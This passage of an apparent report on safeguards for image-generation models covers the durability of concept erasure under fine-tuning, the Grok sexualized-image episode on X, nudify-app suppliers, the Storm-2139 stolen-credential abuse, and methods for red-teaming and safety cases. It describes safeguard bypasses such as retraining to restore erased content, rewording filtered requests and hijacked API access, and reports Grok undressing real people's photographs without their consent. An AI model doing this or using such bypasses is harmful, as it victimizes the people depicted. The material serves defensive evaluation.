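| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

Co-Erasing, which uses pictures as well as words to define the concept to be erased, was among the best methods before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on four photographs of a dog removed most of its protection against evasive prompts. ResAlign was weaker before fine-tuning but hardly changed afterward. SHACE had the lowest rates of prohibited images after fine-tuning, though its rate for evasive prompts nearly doubled.

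The other concepts came back less often. After the same training, ordinary prompts produced guns 14% of the time with Co-Erasing and 6% with SHACE, up from zero for both. Van Gogh's style returned in 8% and 4% of cases, respectively. Nudity may be harder to suppress because it can appear in many kinds of pictures.

The nudity figures probably overstate the danger in absolute terms. The detector counted a picture as a failure if it showed bare feet, armpits or a belly, so a picture of a woman in sandals could count. The comparison between methods is more useful, since all of them were tested with the same detector.

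It is also unclear whether SHACE works for the reason its developers give. After fine-tuning, the success rate of evasive prompts for guns rose by 6 percentage points with SHACE, and by 8 points when the developers protected 30 random heads instead of the stable ones. Leaving some heads alone clearly helped, since the rate rose by 40 points when none were protected. But the two versions differed more before fine-tuning, when the rate was 10% with the stable heads protected and 34% with the random ones. Choosing the stable heads therefore seems to have improved the original erasure more than its durability.

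### Deliberate retraining

Fine-tuning a model on harmless images, such as pictures of a dog, can restore prohibited content by accident, but someone can also restore it deliberately by training on that content. Most of these studies leave out the deliberate case. Zheng and colleagues exclude all later fine-tuning from their threat model because it can in principle restore anything that developers have erased or filtered out. Farashah and colleagues call resistance to relearning an open problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind, including their own, offers a general guarantee against it.

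The Sprigatito experiment suggests why the problem is so hard. At best, erasure leaves a model with no information about the concept, and 200 pictures were enough to teach Sprigatito to a model that had no information about it. A stronger defense would have to change the weights so that the concept is harder to learn than an entirely new one.

Meta-Unlearning, a method from 2025, attempts this. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), it simulates malicious fine-tuning during training and prepares the model so that such fine-tuning also destroys related harmless abilities. Someone who tried to restore nudity might end up with a model that can no longer draw people properly. The simulation needs a lot of memory and computing power because every step of the main training contains a smaller training run. Lawful users could presumably trigger the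 same damage too, for example if an artist fine-tuned the model on pictures that closely resemble the erased concept.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning* proposes a less resource-intensive defense, which developers apply after erasure. It starts from lawful concepts that look like the erased one and so presumably use many of the same internal features. It then restricts changes to the weights to directions that avoid those features, to block the most likely ways for the erased concept to return. It is harder to determine whether this would stop someone with plenty of forbidden pictures and time than whether it survives a short test.

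### The price in lawful pictures

Stronger erasure usually reduces image quality somewhat. A common measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a reference set and is lower when the two are more alike. Farashah and colleagues compared eleven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five kept the success rate of evasive prompts below 5%, but their FIDs were about 14 or higher, and one reached 36. Evasive prompts succeeded more than 30% of the time against every method with an FID below TEA's 13.96.

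The trade-off may not be inevitable. In the comparison by Saha and colleagues, the original model had an FID of 14.23. After erasing nudity, PARSE had 14.24 and its nearest competitor on safety had 16.71. But an average over thousands of ordinary pictures can hide particular losses. In the researchers' examples, several methods could no longer produce a normal picture for "a photo of a person" after erasing nudity. Erasing garbage trucks left some models unable to draw tow trucks, and erasing Van Gogh spoiled other artists' styles.

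A model can also produce fewer unsafe pictures because it has become worse at following any request. Zheng and colleagues used a version of ESD to remove seven kinds of harmful content, including violence and hate, from Z-Image. Afterwards, only 1.3% of the pictures were unsafe, compared with 4.1% for their own method. But the ESD model's score on a test of following ordinary requests fell from 61.2 to 14.5, while their own model scored 55.2. Many of the ESD model's pictures were presumably safe only because they no longer matched the request.

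Some lawful uses disappear even when the method works perfectly. A model that can't draw nudity is of little use to a life-drawing teacher or a medical illustrator. CSAM itself has no lawful use, so the loss there is in the model's ability to produce related lawful images, such as playground scenes and family photographs.

### How much effort these controls add

Creţu and colleagues suggest measuring a safeguard by the time a misuser needs:

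$$t_1 + t_2\,Q$$

Here $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time to make and check one picture, and $Q$ is the number of pictures needed for a good chance of success. A user of a hosted service usually can't adapt the weights, so the safeguard has to make $Q$ large. With a downloaded model, the safeguard also has to make $t_1$ large, ideally close to the time needed to train a model from scratch.

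On a hosted service, even imperfect erasure can add a lot of protection, because the other safeguards remain in place. Suppose a model produces a forbidden picture in half of a user's attempts, and the output filter misses 10% of those pictures. The user then succeeds 5% of the time and, if the attempts are independent, needs 59 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success. If erasure cuts the model's rate to 5%, the user needs 598. The pictures that survive erasure might be harder for the filter to recognize, as seemed to happen in OpenAI's thinking mode. But even if the filter missed 30% of them, the user would need 199 attempts, which would give the service much more time to detect the user through account monitoring.

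With a downloaded model, $Q$ matters less because nobody is counting the attempts. Filtering and erasure still raise $t_1$ by forcing people to retrain the model, which may deter casual misusers. But if one person retrains it and publishes the altered weights, $t_1$ for everyone else falls to the time it takes to download them.

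## What happens to safeguards when a model is built into another product?

In downstream integration, companies build image models into products such as photo editors, messaging apps and social networks. Safeguards in the model's weights carry over, but someone has to set up request screening, output screening and account monitoring again for each product. If a product offers the model without its safeguards, users can make harmful images without retraining the model or getting around a filter.

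### How a product can lose its filters

Suppose a greeting-card company wants customers to design cards by describing them. It buys access to a hosted image model through a programming interface, which lets its software send requests to the provider and get pictures back. The provider also runs a consumer app. If some of the filters are built into that app rather than the service behind it, the card company's requests don't pass through them.

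Other filters come with a strictness setting. If customers complain that the card designer rejects their beach photographs, the company may loosen the setting without checking what else now gets through. The company can also make the model more cautious or more permissive by changing the system prompt, a written instruction that its software sends to the model with each user's request.

New features matter at least as much. Once customers can upload photographs, their coworkers and classmates become possible targets. If the company then adds a public gallery, a picture that only its maker would have seen can reach the person it shows, her friends and her employer. The model itself doesn't change, so a test of the model would give the same result before and after these features are added.

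The provider also can't tell individual users apart, because every request comes from one customer, the card company. Suppose the company sends 100,000 lawful requests a day and the provider's filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 1,000. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to make nude images of a coworker might add 20 more blocks, which the provider wouldn't notice unless the card company passed on an identifier for each user.

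Each company may also assume that the other is screening. The provider expects the card company to know its own customers, and the card company expects a reputable model to come with filters. A contract can settle who is responsible, as OpenAI's rules for developers are meant to, but it doesn't ensure that either company has a filter running. If the card company downloads a model and runs it itself, no provider is screening, so the card company has to do all of it.

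### Grok on X

The best-documented failure of this kind involved Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which also owned the social network X in late 2025. People could use Grok through its app, its website, or a public account on X that replied to anyone who tagged it.

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on the website. In late December, it let everyone on X edit pictures with Grok. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, tag the Grok account and describe a change, and the account would post the altered picture in the same thread, whether or not the person in the photograph agreed.

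For *Grok Unleashed*, an AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. At least a quarter of the posts were requests for an image. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images Grok made, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

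The number of images Grok produced jumped on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the Grok account in the next nine days, about fourteen times the 311,762 in the nine days before. The number of abusive pictures could have risen just as steeply even if Grok had been no more likely to fulfill an abusive request.

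Plain requests worked, so users did not need jailbreaks. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a nonprofit research group, collected 1,625 requests to alter pictures of people during one hour on January 7. CIR's *Grok’d* reports that more than half contained similar or repeated language that served only to undress or degrade someone. CIR found the requests by keyword search, which would tend to favor repetitive ones, so the true share may be lower. Still, even blocking a list of words would have stopped many of these requests until users learned to reword them.

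### Counting the images

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output on X was sexual. AI Forensics gathered about 20,000 images and used Google's Gemini model to describe each one. The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, sorted a random sample with the help of an AI tool.

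| | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children |

The widely repeated figure of 3 million sexualized images is an estimate from CCDH. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualized and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok posted over the 11 days. A random sample of that size would give a sampling error of only about 30,000 images in either direction.

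The definition of a sexualized image matters much more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted realistic pictures of people in sexual positions and of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. CCDH's researchers did not look at the requests, so they could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. Some of the people in swimwear were presumably users who had asked for pictures of themselves. The number of non-consensual intimate images (NCII) among the estimated 3 million sexualized images is therefore unknown.

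The Times arrived at a lower total, 1.8 million, partly because it counted only women, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's images, sexual images of women would make up about 53% of everything Grok posted, still well above the Times's 41%. The Times describes its estimate as conservative, and the two groups must have defined sexual images differently.

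CCDH also found 101 sexualized images in its sample that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because 101 is a small number. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this as at least 23,000 CSAM images. The data don't support that claim, because CCDH's category included children in swimwear, some of the people may have been young-looking adults, and 23,000 is the middle of the range, not its lower end.

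Among the pictures of people who seemed to be 18 or younger, Bouchaud found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. They made up about 0.15% of his sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The two results don't conflict, because his data mostly predate the surge and his category was narrower. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

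For comparison, the Times cites one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were explicit, while many of Grok's pictures showed bikinis, so the numbers measure different things. But the forum took years to build its collection, and people had to go looking for it.

### What changed in January

X first limited who could use the feature. From January 9, only paying subscribers could get images from the Grok account, but the change didn't prevent them from generating images that undressed someone. Critics said X had turned abuse into a premium product. CIR thought the payment requirement could also be useful, because subscribers leave billing details and can't easily open a new account after a ban.

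AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that subscribers made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Yet The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit pictures. Both can be true because AI Forensics looked only at what the Grok account posted publicly.

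On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. X also promised further limits in places where such content is illegal, but did not name them. The Times found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, which suggests that the new rule was tied to particular garments.

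AI Forensics took a second sample on January 13 and 14 and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10%. The number of such images probably fell even more sharply. If subscribers kept making as many images as before and everyone else stopped, the total number of images would have dropped by 78%, and the number showing minimal attire by about 96%.

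It is harder to say which measure was responsible. X announced the ban on revealing edits late on January 14, so AI Forensics collected most or all of its second sample before the announcement. X may have changed the filters a few days earlier without saying so. Subscribers may also have been asking for different things by then, with governments threatening action and journalists watching.

### The app and the website

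The January restrictions covered the Grok account on X. xAI said it had restricted image editing for all Grok users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*), but the Times found that the app and the website still let people make sexual content in private.

These products had always been more permissive. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok from outside X, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so we can't infer much about typical use from them. They do show that full nudity, which was uncommon in the public posts, was easily available outside X. After X began charging, CIR found that the website still required no login, payment or proof of age. A CIR staff member uploaded a childhood photograph of themselves, and the website returned a version in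 a bikini.

Reuters then tested the chatbot directly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters, six men and three women, submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented. Because the subjects were all taking part in the test and nobody requested full nudity or sex acts, the reporters could test Grok realistically without making abusive images of an unwitting stranger.

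Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests from Reuters reporters (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round on January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). A drop of that size could easily be chance in samples this small, and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether it had made any changes between the rounds.

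Of the 24 requests that did not yield a sexualized image, Grok clearly refused only seven, with a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew somebody else.

The reporters put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This suggests the requests were clear enough that a filter could be expected to catch them. The person making the request had stated outright that there was no consent, which a filter normally can't determine from the picture.

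### What a test of the model would have missed

A competent test of Grok's image editing before December would have found the basic problem, because a tester only had to upload a photograph of a clothed colleague and ask Grok to undress them. Vergnolle cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That may be why nobody stopped the launch, but it's also possible that somebody ran the test and the company accepted the result.

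Several other failures lay outside the model. On X, the generated picture appeared automatically under the victim's own post, where her followers would see it and other users could copy the idea. Sending requests to the model and examining the pictures doesn't reveal this problem, because the result is the same whether a picture stays in a private chat or is posted publicly.

X's removal of the images was also incomplete. On January 15, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly available on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget reports that pictures remained reachable at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts containing them. Measuring the model's refusals would not detect this problem.

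Someone who tested only the X account in late January would also have missed the difference between the three products. They would have seen a large improvement, while Reuters was getting sexualized pictures from the chatbot two times out of three. To find such differences, a tester has to try every product that gives people access to the model, and try them all again after each change.

European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned or assessed Grok. AI Forensics points out that X did list generative AI in general as a source of risk. One of the reports also classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the assessments because it was either part of X or closely connected with it. X and Grok's maker had the same owner, so X could hardly claim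 that Grok was an outside company's product that it did not understand.

### xAI's account

On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the first admission, a post from the Grok chatbot's account about "lapses in safeguards" that it was "urgently fixing". Many outlets treated such posts as company statements, but a language model generates them, and it isn't clear that anyone at xAI had approved the wording.

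Musk put the responsibility on users, writing the same day that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That fits xAI's terms of service, under which users own the output and are responsible for it. X's safety team promised action against CSAM, but Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* points out that the team's statement concentrated on children, even though many countries also outlaw sexual deepfakes of adults. By mid-January X declared "zero tolerance" for both. When Reuters sent detailed questions about its test, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

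The company has since become a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool, and said that it had promptly tightened its protections and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police. The claim that it tightened protections is at least partly right, since the large number of such images posted publicly on X fell within about two weeks. Its claim that people had found ways to misuse the tool is less convincing, because the most obvious request worked.

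### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. India's technology ministry ordered a review of Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, and the European Commission opened one on January 26.

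Integration can split legal responsibility as well as engineering responsibility, as it did in Britain. Ofcom, the media regulator, began investigating X on January 12. Three weeks later Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The British law covers pictures that users share with each other, so it applies to what the Grok account posts on X. The law generally does not cover a picture that the chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic, and even then the duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom's powers over the same picture from the same model can therefore depend on where the user typed the request. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, opened a separate investigation that covers both X and xAI, including how they developed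 Grok.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, says that the case is still open after nine months and now concentrates on illegal content. By then, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional notice that X had broken the law. It did find that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography that should have been hidden from them. X fixed this defect, which Ofcom says was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In early December, as the EU's new ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle still described the outcome of the Commission's investigation as open.

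The lawsuits go further than the regulators have, but no court has yet tested their allegations. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under state consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. It also alleges that they misled the public in January about the new restrictions, since the app and website remained available, and were slow to act when users openly traded jailbreaks.

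Virginia's complaint also cites system prompts, published by xAI, that instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "girl" as a sign that someone was underage. If the quotations are accurate, part of the problem was a few lines of text that an employee could have changed in minutes. Testing the image model without those lines might have produced different results.

In August, a Wyoming woman joined a lawsuit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from a photograph of her as a child (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*). Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued on November 18. Her complaint alleges that Grok depicted her in lingerie and without her hijab (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes*). She says that when she reported the pictures, X hid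 them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

An output filter trained to detect nudity would not flag a picture of a woman with uncovered hair. The picture is a violation only because of who she is and what she chose to wear, and the filter would have to compare it with the original to have any chance of detecting that. If her account of the reporting tool is right, the product also led her to think X had dealt with the images, which would have made her less likely to pursue the matter.

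### The companies behind nudify apps

Many smaller businesses were already selling nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, before Grok brought the same capability to a large social network. The operators of these apps don't need to know how to train a model, because they can download modified open-weight models and buy everything else from ordinary technology companies.

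Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues studied 20 popular nudify websites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). Most were explicitly aimed at undressing women, and some also offered to put the person in a sexual position. The sites took payment by methods including credit cards and cryptocurrency. The lack of a filter is the main selling point of these products, so there is no reason to expect their operators to add one.

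The companies that supply the operators are better placed to act. In July 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, analyzed 85 nudify websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Indicator estimated that the business might bring in up to $36 million a year, but the range was wide and extrapolated from a minority of the sites.

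None of these suppliers makes the images. A hosting company sees traffic, a sign-in service sees that someone logged in, and a payment processor sees a merchant's name and a charge. Each can say it has only a small part in the abuse, but each can also stop serving the site without examining any images, because the site advertises what it does. Losing a sign-in button would be a nuisance for an operator, but losing card payments is more serious, as Civitai's experience in 2025 suggests. An operator can still switch to cryptocurrency, but will lose the customers who don't have any.

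App stores are supposed to review products before offering them. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress women in images. Its researchers tested them with AI-generated pictures of women, which avoided victimizing anyone. Together, the apps had more than 700 million downloads. That number is a poor measure of abuse because many were general face-swapping or video tools that people download for other reasons. Their general purpose also explains how a reviewer could approve them, since an app advertised as a photo editor may look harmless until someone asks it to undress a person.

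Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group and journalists asked about them. Engadget noted that both companies kept Grok in their stores that same month, although their rules prohibit apps that make such images and they had removed similar apps from other developers. Grok was harder to remove than a small nudify app because it had tens of millions of users and many lawful functions, and removing it would have meant a conflict with Elon Musk.

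### When someone steals the access

People can also build unauthorized products on a hosted model. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in federal court in Virginia against a group it later called Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that members of the group collected customers' publicly exposed login credentials and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. It says they then altered what the services could do and sold access, along with instructions for making forbidden content. Buyers allegedly made non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of celebrities, among other things.

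The group had effectively built its own integration, which ran through a customer's account. Account monitoring would have pointed first to that customer, whose only mistake was leaving a key where others could find it. If a provider suspends the account, the customer's own product stops working, while the thieves can switch to another stolen key. Limits on blocked requests can be a real obstacle to someone with a single account, but they are much less effective against someone with a supply of other people's accounts.

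Testing the model would not have revealed any of this, because the weakness lay in how customers stored their credentials and how quickly anyone noticed unusual use. One warning sign is a sudden change in what an account requests, such as when a bookkeeping firm that has never generated an image starts generating hundreds of images of celebrities at night.

Microsoft had remedies that the developer of a downloadable model lacks. It revoked the group's access, so the stolen keys stopped working, and strengthened its safeguards. The court also let it seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had no control over pictures that buyers had already made.

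## What evidence would show that a safeguard works?

In late January 2026, after xAI said it had restricted image editing for all Grok users, the chatbot still sexualized people's photographs in two-thirds of Reuters' tests. Outsiders therefore need evidence beyond a company's announcement to tell whether a safeguard works.

### What a filter tells us

Having a content filter does little to distinguish a safe product from an unsafe one, because most large hosted services have filters, and some of those filters fail often. Installing one shows that the company wants to stop some kinds of pictures.

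Passing a demanding misuse test can be much stronger evidence that an image product is safe than having a filter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all image products are reasonably safe, and that 90% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones have a filter. Learning that a product has a filter would raise the chance that it is safe from 50% to only 53%. Suppose also that 70% of the safe products but only 10% of the unsafe ones would pass the test. Learning that a product passed would raise the chance from 50% to 88%.

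A test score is better evidence that a filter works than the filter's existence alone, but it applies only to the requests, version and product that the testers used. The score may not hold once users reword their requests, the company upgrades the image model, or a customer loosens the settings. It also doesn't apply to a downloaded copy of the model that someone runs without the filter.

To support a stronger claim, testers have to try to misuse the product in the form people will get. For a hosted service, that means the whole product, with its filters, accounts and settings. For an open-weight model, it means the weights alone, both as released and after the kinds of fine-tuning users are likely to do. Testers will still miss some weaknesses, so the developer also has to watch for misuse after release.

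### Does this undervalue filters?

A well-tested filter can deserve more trust than untested concept erasure. Some erasure methods seemed to work very well until researchers fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a dog. A developer who announces that it has erased nudity from a model's weights has shown only what it intended to do, and needs to test the erasure as much as it would a filter.

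A filter may also be the best control for a hosted model, where users can't remove it. The company hosting the model can update the filter without retraining the model and apply different rules to different customers, so that a medical illustrator can draw anatomy while a greeting-card app blocks nudity. Erasing nudity from the model's weights would take away the ability to generate it for both customers.

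A more general objection is that no test can prove a model incapable of producing something. Creţu and colleagues describe misuse as a game in which the misuser may first alter the model, then chooses a request and starting noise, and wins if the resulting picture is what they wanted. To prove that nobody can win, a tester would have to try every request with every possible starting noise, on the original model and on every possible altered version.

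Neither testers nor misusers can try everything, but a test can estimate whether someone with a certain amount of skill and time is likely to succeed, which is usually what a company or regulator needs to know. A safeguard is clearly inadequate if testers get a forbidden picture within a dozen attempts. It is harder to interpret a test in which they fail, because the safeguard may be strong or they may have missed the approach that works.

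When people call a filter "weaker evidence", the sensible reading is that we learn less from knowing the filter exists than from seriously trying to misuse the released product. Filters may still work as well as other controls, and a safeguard in the weights also needs to be tested before it gets credit.

### Deciding what to test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, sets out a five-step process in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It designed the process to suit many kinds of misuse.

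A developer starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. A testable requirement might be that a person with one account, a photograph of a clothed coworker and no technical skill can't get a realistic nude picture of that coworker in an evening. "Users may not make NCII" is a rule for users and is too general to test. The developer should also say whether the requirement covers people who share bypasses on a forum, since they are harder to stop.

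The developer then lists the safeguards, which may block harmful results, keep misusers off the service, or keep the other safeguards effective over time. Next it gathers evidence and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it explains why all this is enough to meet the requirement. The institute recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review it.

Stating the requirement in advance matters because a developer can nearly always find some test that its product passes. If it has promised to protect people in uploaded photographs, it can't later rely on a good score on typed requests.

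### What 300 clean results mean

Suppose testers send 300 requests of one kind and never get a forbidden picture. If each request had a probability $r$ of producing one, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result would be

$$(1-r)^{300}$$

If a harmful request gets past the safeguard with probability $r$, the chance that 300 independent tests all come back clean is $(1-r)^{300}$, which is about 0.05 at $r$ = 1%. A higher rate would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so 1% is the approximate 95% upper bound. For $n$ clean tests, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so showing that fewer than one request in 10,000 succeeds would take about 30,000 clean tests.

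A safeguard that blocks all 300 test attempts offers limited reassurance, because that result can only just rule out a success rate of 1%. At that rate, a misuser who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that a misuser would need 10,000 attempts to have the same chance, testers have to make about 10,000 themselves.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the testers used ten wordings, 30 times each. In the extreme case where each wording either always works or never does, the repetitions add no information, so the testers have effectively run ten tests and the upper bound is 26%.

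The bound also applies only to the kind of request tested. A test of 300 typed descriptions doesn't measure how well the safeguard handles uploaded photographs. If the testers divided the 300 requests equally among six kinds, each kind would get 50, and finding no failures in one kind would show only that its failure rate was probably below 6%.

A poor grader weakens the result further. In one set of images mentioned earlier, the nudity detector NudeNet found only 8% of the pictures that people considered explicit. Testers who relied on a detector that bad could get 300 apparently clean results even if about 12% of the images were explicit.

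Even with a perfect grader, random testing can miss a rare weakness that people later share. If 0.5% of the requests in a large collection get past the safeguard, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them.

### Testers who adapt

A fixed set of requests takes little effort to run and is useful for comparing versions of a product. But it can't show what happens when a user learns from a refusal, so a good test plan also includes adaptive red teaming, in which testers keep changing their approach.

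*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might test the safeguards on a hosted AI assistant. The testers should be more capable on average than the expected misusers and have at least the same resources. The developer pays them well for each success, and they own no shares in the company, since a stake in it might tempt them to go easy on it. The developer may repair the weaknesses they find, as it would in normal operation, but it doesn't otherwise train its safeguards on their requests, because the safeguards might then work well only against those testers.

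The developer records how many harmful requests each tester fulfills and how long it takes. These records are more useful than a single pass or fail result because they show whether a misuser would need ten minutes or ten days.

Account bans complicate the test, since a banned tester can't look for other weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting testers continue and adding the time they would have needed to replace each banned account. A separate team measures that time. Suppose a tester needs six hours to get a forbidden picture and would have been banned four times. If a new account takes three hours to set up, the bans add 12 hours, for a total of 18. If it takes five minutes, the bans add only 20 minutes.

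### Testing what people will use

For an open-weight model, testers should switch off the filters and also fine-tune the weights, because a test that uses only prompts can't show how easily someone could retrain the model. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025), a conference presentation, lists "reliance on prompting strategies" and a lack of standard test sets among the problems with assessing models for child safety.

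Some fine-tuning trials should use harmless pictures, because ordinary customers can weaken a safeguard by accident. Others should deliberately try to restore the removed ability, using a lawful stand-in for the harmful content. The developer can then compare the data and computing time this took with what the model needs to learn something new. If the model relearned an erased object from 20 pictures but needed 200 to learn an unfamiliar one, the erasure evidently left much of the old knowledge in place.

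For a hosted model, testers need to test every app, website and programming interface that offers it, with free and paid accounts, because safeguards can differ between them, as they did for Grok. They should upload photographs, make a series of edits, and report a picture to see whether the company removes it.

A passing result also applies only to the version tested, so the developer should test again whenever it changes the model, a filter's threshold or the system prompt, or adds a feature such as image uploads. For small changes, it could rerun the fixed requests and save the more expensive adaptive tests for large ones.

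### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", according to a British defense standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper distinguishes inability cases, which are arguments that the model can't do the harmful thing, from control cases, which are arguments that it can but that other measures prevent misuse.

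This distinction fits image models well. Data filtering and concept erasure could support an inability case, which still applies after someone downloads the weights, at least until that person retrains them. Content filters and account bans support a control case, which applies only where the filters and bans are running.

Clymer and colleagues work through a control case. They break the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. Adapted to a hosted photo editor, part of it might look like this:

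| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The test requests resemble real misuse | Comparison with victims' reports and blocked requests |
| The testers are at least as capable as likely misusers | Their record on other products and their pay for successes |
| The tested product matches the live one | Version records and spot checks of the live service |
| Bans slow misusers down | A separate test of how long it takes to get a new account |
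| The company repairs weaknesses quickly | Repair times from practice drills and past incidents |

This format lets a critic see which claim to attack. If the company tested only its website but also sells access to other businesses, the third claim fails, however good the test scores are.

To connect test results with harm, Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected harm in a year as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

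Here $a$ is the number of people who try and $D$ is the harm from each success. The function $f(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds. Safeguards reduce $p(t)$ by making each success take longer. The product's contribution is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm if it had never existed.

Suppose 1,000 people want a fake nude of a coworker. Of these, 700 would give up after ten minutes, 200 after two hours and 100 after a day. If the editor produces the picture in five minutes, all 1,000 succeed. If safeguards raise the time to one hour, 300 succeed, and at four hours, 100 do. But if a nudify app already lets people do this in an hour, 300 would succeed without the editor. An unprotected editor would then add 700 victims, and one that took an hour or longer to bypass would add none.

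Real inputs are much less certain. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Their example concerns large-scale harm that takes a novice more than two weeks of effort to cause, and they allow the developer a month to correct a deployment that is becoming too dangerous. They also say this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

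Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a fast-moving threat because a single successful request can harm someone. If images spread as fast as Grok's did, an image service would need to respond within hours. Responding is even harder with downloaded models, which the example doesn't cover. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, presents the example as one possible path for developers to adapt.

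### Testing for CSAM without breaking the law

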